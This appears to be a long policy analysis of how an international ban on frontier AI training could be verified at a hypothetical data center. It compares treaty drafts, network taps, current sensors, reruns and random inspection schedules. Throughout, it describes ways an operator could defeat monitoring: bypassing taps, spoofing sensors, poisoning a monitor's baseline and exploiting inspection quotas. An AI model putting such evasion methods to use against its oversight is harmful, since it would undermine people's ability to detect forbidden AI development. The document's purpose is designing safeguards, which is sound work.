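The November agreement centralizes as little as possible because its drafters expect the United States and China to insist on checking for themselves. The CTB would have to give both countries everything it learned, without filtering. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore probably monitor Lindmoor under the November agreement, whereas agency officials would do so under the website draft.

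Those inspectors would also control what the site could train. The November agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the operator would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. They could not remove data or storage devices from the site. Lindmoor would pass 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes at full speed, so almost any serious training there would need approval from both countries' inspectors.

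### Finding and registering the chips

Both drafts cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three of Lindmoor's 2,500 servers would exceed that threshold. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, it would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

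Lindmoor could stay where it is, under its present owner. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. The November drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. But 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, and the November agreement allows lowering the limit to eight. A lower limit would mean many more sites to find, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to locate.

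Better algorithms would push the limit down further. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, what takes 16 chips today would take about five in a year and fewer than two a year later. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider impractical and wrong. This is one reason they would restrict AI research as well as training.

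The rules on moving chips would make some excuses harder to use. If Lindmoor's operator said that three missing chips were away for repair, inspectors could ask for the notice it should have given 14 days before shipping them. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. But an operator could move chips in a safety or security emergency and report it afterwards, so a dishonest operator might try to invent one.

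States would also have to keep their sites accessible and few enough to monitor. As an example of accessibility, the November draft suggests that a team should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Travel time matters for visiting inspectors but hardly at all for those who live nearby, so the draft evidently doesn't assume that every site would have resident inspectors.

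### Continuous verification without resident inspectors

Under Article VII of both drafts, states accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at their declared clusters. The article then lists methods that this may include:

- inspectors at the site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms built into the chips or added later
- the operator's declarations of what the chips have done
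- reruns of declared work to check those declarations

Inspectors are one option among several, and the agency may add others. If Lindmoor's instruments ran without interruption and the agency trusted them, the site could comply without resident inspectors. A resident inspector would not make verification continuous, because inspectors have to sleep and, even when awake, could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at the racks.

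The drafters' precedents include both continuous monitoring by instruments and inspectors stationed on site. The IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with instruments that work around the clock, and has more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site, a requirement close to the November rule for approving training runs.

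These precedents show that private companies can operate under permanent supervision. But the power plant and slaughterhouse inspectors work for the companies' own government, and the foreign monitors at Cold War missile factories had to stay outside the plant. None of the drafters' examples involves foreign officials who live at a site and have regular access to the equipment inside.

Monitoring Lindmoor from its perimeter would not be enough. According to the website draft's commentary, power use, heat and network traffic give only some clues about a data center's work, and reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of cameras, mechanisms in the chips and inspectors. The treaty text makes inspectors optional, but the drafters expect to need them in practice.

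The need for continuous verification depends on the site. Data centers that have trained frontier models might be monitored more closely, while military and intelligence sites might have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. The November drafters concede that states might see these differences as unfair.

### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify

If the agency concluded that its methods could not rule out forbidden work at Lindmoor, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved instruments would then keep checking that they stayed off.

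If inspectors visit only periodically and can't establish what Lindmoor's chips did last week, the chips keep running while governments argue about it, which favors the operator. Under the switch-off rule, the chips would have to stop. Lindmoor's chips cost about $625 million at the drafters' 2025 price, so the owner would have a strong reason to help inspectors find a method that worked. Chip factories would likewise have to halt production of AI chips if nobody could monitor it.

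The rule also simplifies verification, because it is much easier to prove that chips are idle than to prove what busy chips are doing. With its chips off, Lindmoor would draw far less than its usual 26 megawatts, so a trusted electricity meter and a few cameras could do most of the checking.

Neither draft specifies how much assurance is sufficient, so the agency would have to judge. Under the November agreement, any member of the Executive Council can veto a CTB decision. The United States could therefore block an order to switch off an American data center, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The other side could then raise a dispute, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, take the cyber or military action the agreement permits. The website draft gives no state such a veto, so a great power might refuse to sign it.

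### Why the drafters want access from the start

The drafters favor continuous verification on site mainly because they think a single failure could be fatal. They note that the NPT probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider one superintelligence, built by anyone, as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. The prospect of a visit three months after a violation may deter a government that fears exposure, but the visit can't undo what the government has already built.

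This argument is weaker for a single run just above the limit. The November drafters set the limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous. If they are right, inspectors who found such a run a few weeks late would probably still have time to act. Continuous verification matters more as algorithms improve and that margin shrinks, or if a state trains far above the limit.

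Their other reason is that today's chips probably have security flaws that would let owners get around remote monitoring. Until more secure chips exist, they see two choices: monitor the chips continuously on site or switch them off.

The November drafters rely on estimates from a 2024 report on secure chips by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security. The three expected that mechanisms able to resist a capable state trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. More than a year later, the drafters knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take another two to five years. They hope that adding the mechanisms to existing chips would take one or two years more. On those figures, Lindmoor would need intensive on-site monitoring for about three to seven years.

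The inspectors' presence is therefore meant to decline. Under the conference version of the agreement, published in July 2026, inspectors would still begin with ongoing physical access to the chips. As mechanisms in the chips improved, operators could use the chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. This would give Lindmoor's owner and the host government a reason to support research on those mechanisms. However, that version sets no timetable for reducing inspections and no test that the new chips would have to pass. A government that agreed to temporary access would have to trust the agency, or a rival government, to give up that access.

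Even with ongoing access, inspectors might not be able to answer every question about use. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly when verification required distinguishing benign AI from dangerous AI. The November drafters think training a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous work by an existing one, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025 they were not very worried about this, because models then didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up such research much, but models have improved a great deal since. The drafters warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible.

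### Challenge inspections for undeclared sites

Even the closest inspection of Lindmoor would reveal nothing about a warehouse that its government had never declared. The November drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 5 to 50 sites of Lindmoor's size. Intelligence services could probably find a secret site with 10,000 chips, but the drafters are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. The drafters calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days.

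Both drafts therefore add challenge inspections. Under *Article X* of the website draft, a state with credible information could request one, and a majority of the Executive Council would have to approve it. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the team, so the agency would keep lists of acceptable inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

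A day's notice is far too long for checking what chips are computing, but it works better for an undeclared site, where the chips themselves are the violation. The host could not secretly empty a large data center in 24 hours while officials search every truck. The host might get more warning, though, because if the accusing state used the drafts' dispute procedure first, the host would have five days to explain itself before the notice period began.

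The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year could also become a problem in a large country. Aluminum smelters use about as much electricity as large data centers, and the November drafters suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none conceals chips. If each visit counted toward the limit, inspectors could reach it quickly and would then depend on the host to admit them voluntarily.

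The two drafts differ most over who can prevent an inspection. The November agreement requires consensus in a council that begins with two members, China and the United States, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The agreement relies on each country's own intelligence services to compensate. A veto would also look suspicious, but American officials who suspected a secret Chinese site would still have no right to enter it. Challenge inspections would therefore work best against smaller countries, which are less likely to have enough chips for a secret frontier project.

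### The first two years

An appendix to the November agreement describes how governments could bring existing chips under monitoring, starting with the largest clusters.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time for the smallest of them to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 28 hours |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
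| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they could be used to break the rules fastest and are the easiest to find. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centers, so governments could register most of the world's chips long before they had registered most of its clusters.

On the first day, domestic officials and international inspectors would arrive at Lindmoor to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft or satellites monitored the site for suspicious activity. The site could usually keep serving customers. To begin monitoring that soon, states would have to train inspectors and prepare equipment before the agreement took effect. Companies that expected an agreement could install cameras and devices that limit network speeds in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

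By day 100, inspectors would also be accompanying all major shipments as owners of smaller clusters moved their chips to secure facilities. The need for inspectors might therefore peak in the first few months, when the agency was newest. For the period after that, the appendix lists "regular facility inspections," satellite monitoring and interviews, but gives no frequency for the inspections.

The appendix's timetable doesn't quite match the treaty text. Article V gives states 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, while the appendix allows two years to register those with 16 to 100 chips. Under the appendix, owners should have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the extra time may be for finding unreported ones. But a government still finding them after a year would have missed its Article V deadline, even if it had followed the appendix exactly.

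The commentary on Article V also suggests a slower alternative. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come first, within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. Lindmoor would then have until day 40 instead of day 1, more than enough time for a dishonest operator to remove some of its chips. The commentary acknowledges that a staged approach could help states hide chips, but it might better match the number of inspectors available.

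### Staffing, shifts and access inside

The drafts specify precisely when a register is due but give much less detail about inspectors' daily work. They don't specify how many inspectors a site like Lindmoor would need, whether any would have to be there at night, or whether inspectors could enter the server halls alone, open a server or read its logs. The website drafters, who describe themselves as neither policymakers nor experts in international law, haven't fully written the annexes that would hold such details. Under Article VII, the agency would choose and update the verification methods.

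These details determine how intrusive the agreement would be. One version might install sealed cameras and power meters at Lindmoor and send inspectors whenever an alarm went off. Another might station teams of foreign inspectors there in shifts, with keys to both halls. Both could count as continuous verification under Article VII, but a government might readily accept the cameras and refuse the teams.

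The gaps would affect security as well. Suppose a camera fails at two in the morning and the nearest inspector is 12 hours away. Lindmoor needs only about 14 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. An annex would have to specify whether the chips must stop until someone arrives or whether other instruments are enough to cover the gap. If the chips had to stop for every fault, the owner might prefer resident inspectors because they could repair the camera sooner. The owner might also prefer them because of the approval rule for training, since a run of an hour or two might otherwise have to wait most of a day for inspectors to arrive.

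A staffing rule written now might soon be obsolete, but the November agreement includes a possible way to find out what works. Its six-stage path starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, followed by confidential exchanges about data centers and advance notice of large training runs. In the third stage, the United States and China would test ways to verify chip use while they negotiated the limits. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The drafters call this path hypothetical, but MIRI included a similar one in its May 2026 summary because it doesn't expect governments to adopt the full agreement immediately.

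The website advises against taking smaller steps first, warning that governments would wait until it was too late. But the two governments could run a trial at a few data centers during the negotiations, without delaying the ban, and use the results to write the annex on staffing and access.

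## The case for instruments first and inspectors as a check

MIRI's drafters want inspectors at sites like Lindmoor because they don't yet trust the instruments. Two studies from July 2025 start with the instruments and have people install, test and repair them. One is the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and the other is by Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at the research institute RAND. The disagreement with MIRI is mostly about whether instruments or inspectors should come first, and Aaron Scher helped write both MIRI's agreement and the Oxford report.

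A device on one of Lindmoor's cables can keep recording traffic when no inspector is there. Harack and colleagues also hesitate to make an agreement depend on people, because a host could employ only loyal staff and keep witnesses away from interviewers. They see personnel-based checks as a useful second system that states could set up fairly quickly.

Their assumptions also favor instruments. They assume that developers will be able to split training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. An agreement would then have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and an agency would struggle to send inspectors to all of them often.

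### Recording devices and a shared data center

The Oxford design needs two things that don't exist yet. The first is narrow-purpose verification hardware, meaning devices that do one job, such as recording what passes through a network cable. The second is a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together, where neither side can read the other's data.

Cryptographic commitments connect the devices at Lindmoor to the neutral data center. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but if Lindmoor's operator later presents the file, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that nothing has changed. The devices would make commitments while the chips worked. The operator would later bring the matching data to the data center, where software would test it against the rules and release only the result.

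Harack and colleagues prefer to put new devices outside the AI chips. They think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, while new mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to spread. Those mechanisms might also need help from Nvidia or Huawei, and a rival state couldn't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A simple recording device doesn't have to be made in the most advanced factory, so rivals could manufacture it together or test the finished product.

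Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the results. Sites with suitable chips could use this to make the commitments. A site could also use both methods, so that if one had a flaw, the other would still work.

All of this depends on the equipment being what the parties think it is, so both sides would inspect the hardware at every site involved and then monitor it continuously. Inspectors would confirm that buildings and hardware comply "at the outset and intermittently thereafter," which could mean every month or every few years.

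The Oxford report also describes assessors, who judge compliance by examining code, data and models inside a tightly controlled facility. An assessor could reach a conclusion about Lindmoor without going there. States would have to decide whether to involve human judgment in every check or only in the rare cases where the automated system's result was ambiguous.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They break verification into four questions. Did the declared computation produce the declared models and outputs? Do those models, data and code have the required properties? Can the operator account for all the computing at known sites? And is anyone hiding other sites?

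They propose six layers of evidence, based partly on 18 expert interviews. Each layer could answer all four questions by itself if states built it fully. The last column of the table follows from the equipment each layer needs.

| Layer | Evidence | Work at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces that chips log of their own activity | Replacing insecure chips and checking new ones |
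| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Fitting the taps and looking for cables that bypass them |
| Analog sensors | Power use, compared with reruns of declared work | Fitting sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | None |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, checked for inconsistencies | None, if staff can travel |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | None that the host agrees to |

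None of the layers is a routine inspection. Three of them depend on equipment and need a team at Lindmoor at least once. Another three need almost nobody there, even though they depend on people.

The layers would also become available at different times. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors.

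### One day's work, from declaration to comparison

Suppose Lindmoor's operator declares that all 20,000 chips will run a chatbot all day Tuesday. It gives the verifiers commitments to the chatbot's weights and program, which doesn't require anyone to visit.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, makes taps that record traffic the default way to collect evidence. According to the paper, the records can identify each forward pass (a single run of data through the model), the hardware that performed it, and when it ran. The operator keeps the traffic itself, which contains customers' conversations, and the verifiers receive only commitments.

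The taps work without visitors once someone has installed them and confirmed that no cable bypasses them. This is easiest where cables leave the building. Taps there would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a data center, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). Far more data moves between racks, so operators will probably phase in the internal taps, according to the same note.

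On Wednesday, the verifiers choose a random sample of Tuesday's records. They must do this after the operator has made its commitments, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for those items alone. The verifiers can choose the sample from an office in another country.

A small sample can reveal even limited falsification. Suppose Tuesday's record contains a million pieces, each representing the same amount of computation, and the verifiers draw 1,000. If the operator had falsified 1 percent of the pieces, the chance of missing every false one would be about 1 in 23,000. If it had falsified only 0.1 percent, it would have a 37 percent chance of going undetected that day, but a less than 0.1 percent chance of going undetected for a week if it did the same every day. At Lindmoor, 0.1 percent is only 20 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach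 10^24 FLOP.

Harack and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a developer who splits a large training run into a thousand small jobs. Verifiers don't have to test every job, because random tests would probably catch a scheme that size.

The operator then brings the data for the sampled pieces to a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have secured. The cluster runs the declared program on the recorded inputs. Rerunning 1,000 pieces out of a million takes a thousandth of Lindmoor's computing, or about three servers if the cluster uses similar chips. One cluster could therefore serve many data centers, and people would have to guard the cluster's building instead of every data center.

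Finally, the cluster compares its outputs with the recorded ones. An honest operator might fail this test, because chips can round numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different answers. If verifiers tolerated small differences, a dishonest operator could hide data in them. Baker and colleagues therefore include ways to make inference results repeatable.

Verifiers could check training in a similar way by rerunning the steps between two saved copies of a model. But an operator might write code or choose data specifically to pass a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

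Cryptography might eventually replace the rerun. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model's weights, so neither side would need to guard a trusted cluster. In the system overview, such proofs remain the backup plan until the technology matures.

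Whichever method the verifiers use, a match shows that the declared program produced the recorded output. Someone still has to examine the program to decide whether the agreement permits it. Matching also cannot detect work that was never recorded. An operator could disconnect 1,000 chips from the monitored network and train models on them, and every sampled record would still be genuine. The third of the six layers addresses this by comparing the total declared work with physical measurements such as power use.

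### What a current sensor can detect

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such measurement. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current going into a GPU, using a coil around the power cable. The GPU was idle for some of this time and ran training or inference for the rest.

Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Verifiers using this method wouldn't have to guess how an operator might cheat. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When he inserted training between periods of inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

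That is an excellent result for one GPU, but if each of Lindmoor's 20,000 chips had its own monitor with the same rate of false alarms, the site would have about 2,300 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would give 23 an hour, far too many to send an inspector each time. Software would have to look for patterns across the monitors, since a large training run would probably set off thousands of them together, while false alarms might be scattered. If the verifiers saw a suspicious pattern, they could rerun more of the work from that hour and visit only if the rerun failed.

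The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, the monitor raises false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. But if an operator secretly runs training while the verifiers are making the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses the violation without raising false alarms on permitted work, so it gives the verifiers no sign of the problem.

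An inspector could prevent this by supervising the recording at Lindmoor, or by making it on identical chips elsewhere. The operator might need a new recording whenever it installed different chips or changed its work enough to cause constant alarms. Inspectors would then visit when a new recording was needed rather than on a fixed schedule, and each recording would give the operator another chance to corrupt it.

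### Audited sites in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes instruments like these in a political plan. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race between AI companies that ends in disaster. *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, countries make AI research public, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

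Plan A would bring 98.5 percent of AI chips into audited data centers called "whitesites," according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). For every million chips in the world, 15,000 would remain outside, or three-quarters as many as Lindmoor has. According to the summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and chips that nobody can track would not become a practical way to cheat for about ten years.

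The plan introduces verification in two phases, which Lui (2026) distinguishes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. In the first phase, verifiers establish that monitored chips run only permitted, finished models. In the second, developers may train new models within agreed limits, and verifiers check that they comply. The second phase is harder to verify because verifiers can no longer treat all training as a violation.

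One tool for the first phase is a version of the network limits that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and restrict the slower one that carries questions and answers. If each rack at Lindmoor could send 10 megabytes a second, it could send more than a million words of text a second, but a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges such updates constantly, so it would become extremely slow. Developers might get around the limit with methods that exchange updates rarely or compress them heavily.

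Inspectors could confirm that the fast cables were gone and that the devices limiting the slow network were in place, and on their next visit they could check whether anyone had put the cables back. When training resumed in the second phase, Lindmoor would need its fast network again, so the inspectors would lose their simplest test. Verification would then depend much more on taps, reruns and the examination of programs.

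*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) describes a scenario in which the countries resume building more capable models in January 2030. They can do so because they quickly became confident that they could stop others from stealing model weights. Without that confidence, they could remain paused. Larsen also describes continuing disagreement within the team about secret AI projects, which instruments at declared sites cannot detect.

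If governments wanted a pause before the instruments were ready, they would have to start with inspectors. David (in Somerville), who describes himself as a non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause today would mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The instruments would allow the data centers to restart. Lindmoor might stay shut down for months while inspectors confirmed that it was off, then restart one group of racks at a time as technicians fitted the taps. This resembles MIRI's rule for chips that nobody can verify, except that Plan A is meant to get most of them running again.

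Under Plan A, the world would keep adding chips that developers couldn't use for the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly redirect those chips to that research, a risk that a shutdown avoids. Tom Davidson, whose criticism Larsen cites, calls this idle potential "dry tinder." Larsen thinks a version of the plan that limited the number of chips might answer this criticism and be easier to enforce.

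Lui worries instead that if researchers put nearly all their effort into verifying inference, governments may be able to check a complete halt to training but not anything milder. They might then have to choose between extending the halt and allowing training that nobody could verify.

### Auditing how companies use their chips

Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, have since proposed a scheme that companies could begin without a treaty. Under *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), AI companies would publish how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers or studying safety.

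Each company would log every job, including who ran it, the type of chip and the chip-hours used. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would estimate how much of its computing was idle. In an example from Dean and Larsen, research into greater capabilities takes 64 percent of the total and serving customers takes 19 percent.

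They suggest publishing the figures every two weeks. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company had classified as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If disguised capabilities work took a tenth of the computing in that category, the sample would include at least one disguised project about 96 percent of the time. Splitting the work into smaller projects wouldn't help the company, because their combined share would stay the same. But the auditor would still have to recognize a disguised project from its description.

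Auditors could do much of this from an office, since the main evidence is a database. That makes the scheme quick to start, but the database contains only what the company has logged. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on computing that nobody effectively monitors. He wants outside auditors to verify the disclosures, ideally with government support. A government could give the auditors the right to enter Lindmoor and compare its chips and power use with the log.

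Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand a company with a strong reason to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing could be misclassified, the audit could easily distinguish a research share of 15 percent from one of 64 percent, but could not reliably distinguish it from one of 20 percent.

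This would be good enough for Larsen and Dean's purpose. When they introduced the scheme, they estimated that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail. The same margin would be much too loose for MIRI's limit on training. Six percent of Lindmoor is 1,200 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten days, before the next disclosure was due.

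### Who trusts the instruments?

If Lindmoor were in China and the United States supplied the taps, the Chinese government might suspect that the taps were sending secrets to the United States. If China supplied them, the Americans might suspect that the recordings were false. The Oxford report proposes joint manufacture for simple devices, but this would be slow and awkward for the powerful machines that rerun the samples.

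The system overview proposes a design meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. The design separates the fast machines that redo the work from very simple devices that calculate commitments, compare results and control what information leaves. Each side can then rely on devices it trusts. The design also repeats calculations on several different devices, so an American machine and a Chinese one could check the same sample. If their answers differed, both governments would know that something was wrong, though not necessarily who was responsible.

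Tampering is harder to deal with from a distance. An operator might reroute a cable around a tap, or feed a sensor a false signal. The system overview therefore supplements seals and secret keys in the hardware with physical monitoring, an accounting of the site's resources and periodic wiping of the chips' memory, which would erase forbidden work in progress. Baker and colleagues would put servers in tamper-proof enclosures and have all parties vet the taps and sensors thoroughly before installation.

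Some supporters of a slowdown would rather begin with inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors rank a developer's jobs by the computing power they use and audit the largest for forbidden research. This avoids the wait for new devices, but the inspectors would have to read code and understand what researchers were doing. The approach is probably compatible with the Oxford report as a stopgap, since the report treats the speed of checks by people as an advantage but does not favor an agreement that depends on them alone.

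Even with mature instruments, repairs could bring inspectors back often. Suppose each of Lindmoor's 2,500 servers sat in a tamper-proof enclosure that had to be opened once a year. Technicians would open about seven a day. If an inspector had to witness every opening, the site would need a permanent team, much like the one in MIRI's more demanding version. The operator could instead replace the whole enclosure with a sealed spare and store the old one unopened until an inspector checked it. Inspectors would then need to visit only about once a month, provided the operator could afford the spare servers and both sides trusted the storeroom.

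## How visit frequency, notice and random selection affect detection

Whether one visit a month is enough depends on how long the evidence of a violation lasts and how likely a visit during that time is to reveal it. None of the drafts combines these with visit frequency to calculate a detection probability for a site like Lindmoor, so the Lindmoor figures that follow are illustrations and not anyone's proposal.

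### Visits at random times

Imagine that inspectors come to Lindmoor at random times, on average r times a year. A violation leaves something to find for T years, and each visit in that period has a chance q of revealing it. The probability of detection is

1 − exp(−rqT)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The product rqT is the average number of successful visits during the violation, and exp(−rqT) is the chance that there are none.

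If q is 0.8 and the evidence lasts three months, four visits a year give a detection probability of about 55 percent, and twelve give about 91 percent. The table keeps q at 0.8 and varies the number of visits a year and how long the evidence lasts.

| Average visits a year | Evidence lasts 14 hours | 2 weeks | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 12% | 55% | 96% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 31% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
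| 52 | 6% | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 14-hour column shows the time Lindmoor needs to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to visit about 1,800 times a year, or five times a day, to have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run in progress. Making the evidence last longer is much more practical. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) treats nuclear facilities in the same way. It defines T as how long traces of misuse remain at the facility, which can be longer than the misuse itself.

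Since r and q only matter as a product, eight visits that each have a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation are as good as four with an 80 percent chance. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) describe a similar choice in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission. An agency can decide how quickly it wants to detect a violation, then reach that target with a few thorough visits or with many that are each more likely to miss it.

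### Why a known schedule fails

If Lindmoor's operator knew that inspectors came on the first day of each quarter, it could start a forbidden run as soon as they left and have almost three months to finish it and wipe the chips. If no trace remained, the next inspection would have no chance of detecting the run, however thorough it was.

Random timing removes this option because the end of one visit gives the operator no information about when the next will start. With an average of twelve visits a year, the chance that one begins on any given day is about 3 percent, even on the day after a team has left. The operator can reduce the risk by working faster, but no day is without risk. Evenly spaced visits on secret dates would work only until the operator noticed the pattern.

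Fixed visits are better than random ones at detecting violations that last longer than the gap between visits. If the evidence lasted a year, four quarterly visits would have a 99.8 percent chance of revealing it, compared with 96 percent for random visits at the same average rate. Random visits sometimes cluster, and with four a year on average, there is a 37 percent chance that a given three-month period has none. At the European Union's nuclear facilities, unannounced inspections supplement the regular ones planned by EURATOM, the EU's nuclear safeguards authority, according to Avenhaus and Krieger.

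A quota can make even random visits partly predictable. If Lindmoor's agreement allowed exactly four visits a year and the agency picked the dates at random, all four would fall before October in about a third of years. The operator would then know that no inspector could come for the rest of the year. MIRI's website draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year, which creates the same problem for a whole country.

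Mathematicians have studied inspection quotas since the test ban talks. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as suspicious earthquakes. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends his work to a cheater who can count the visits and may violate the rules several times, for example by diverting nuclear material until there is enough for a bomb. The inspector's best strategy depends only on how many visits and how many periods remain. The agency could therefore draw lots each month to decide whether to inspect, with odds based on those two numbers, without knowing how much the cheater valued each violation. It would still sometimes use its last visit early, leaving the remaining months uninspected.

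Choosing sites by lot is much better at catching a widespread violation than one confined to a single site. If Lindmoor is one of ten sites and inspectors draw two each quarter, it has a 41 percent chance of receiving no visit in a year. Inspectors would have only a 16 percent chance of detecting a violation there that lasted one quarter. But if the government were misusing all ten sites, a single quarter's two visits would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it.

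### Sampling chips inside the site

For hardware, inspectors can raise q by checking more chips. If somebody has altered a share s of the chips, checking n chips at random has a probability of about 1 − (1 − s)^n of finding at least one altered chip. If 1 percent of the chips at Lindmoor were altered, or 200 chips, inspectors would need to check about 160 chips for an 80 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip and about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

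The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1 percent of a million chips were altered, finding one would also take about 300 checks. But if only 200 of the million were altered, or 0.02 percent, finding one would take about 15,000 checks. An agreement meant to detect a fixed number of altered chips therefore needs more checks as the world's stock grows.

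These figures assume that inspectors choose each chip separately, which might be inconvenient at Lindmoor because each server holds eight. A team could check about 300 chips by opening 38 servers and examining every chip inside, but if the 200 altered chips filled 25 servers, this method would lower the chance of finding any from 95 to 32 percent. Inspectors would do better to check one chip in each of 300 servers, even though that means opening many more.

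Spreading the same number of checks over more visits can also improve the chance of detection. Suppose the operator alters 1 percent of the chips for three months, then changes them back. Four random visits a year with 300 checks each would have a 61 percent chance of catching this, while twelve with 100 checks each would have an 85 percent chance. The extra visits would increase travel costs and disruption, and would use up a quota of visits three times as fast.

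### Shavit's chip logs

Inspectors cannot learn what chips did last week by counting them, unless the chips keep a record. In 2023, Shavit proposed a system with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number outside the system.

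Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their logs and ask the operator to explain the snapshots. If the operator could not connect a snapshot to a permitted run, the inspectors would have evidence of a violation. Because the log remains after the run ends, T becomes the lifetime of the log, and a visit could detect the violation even months later.

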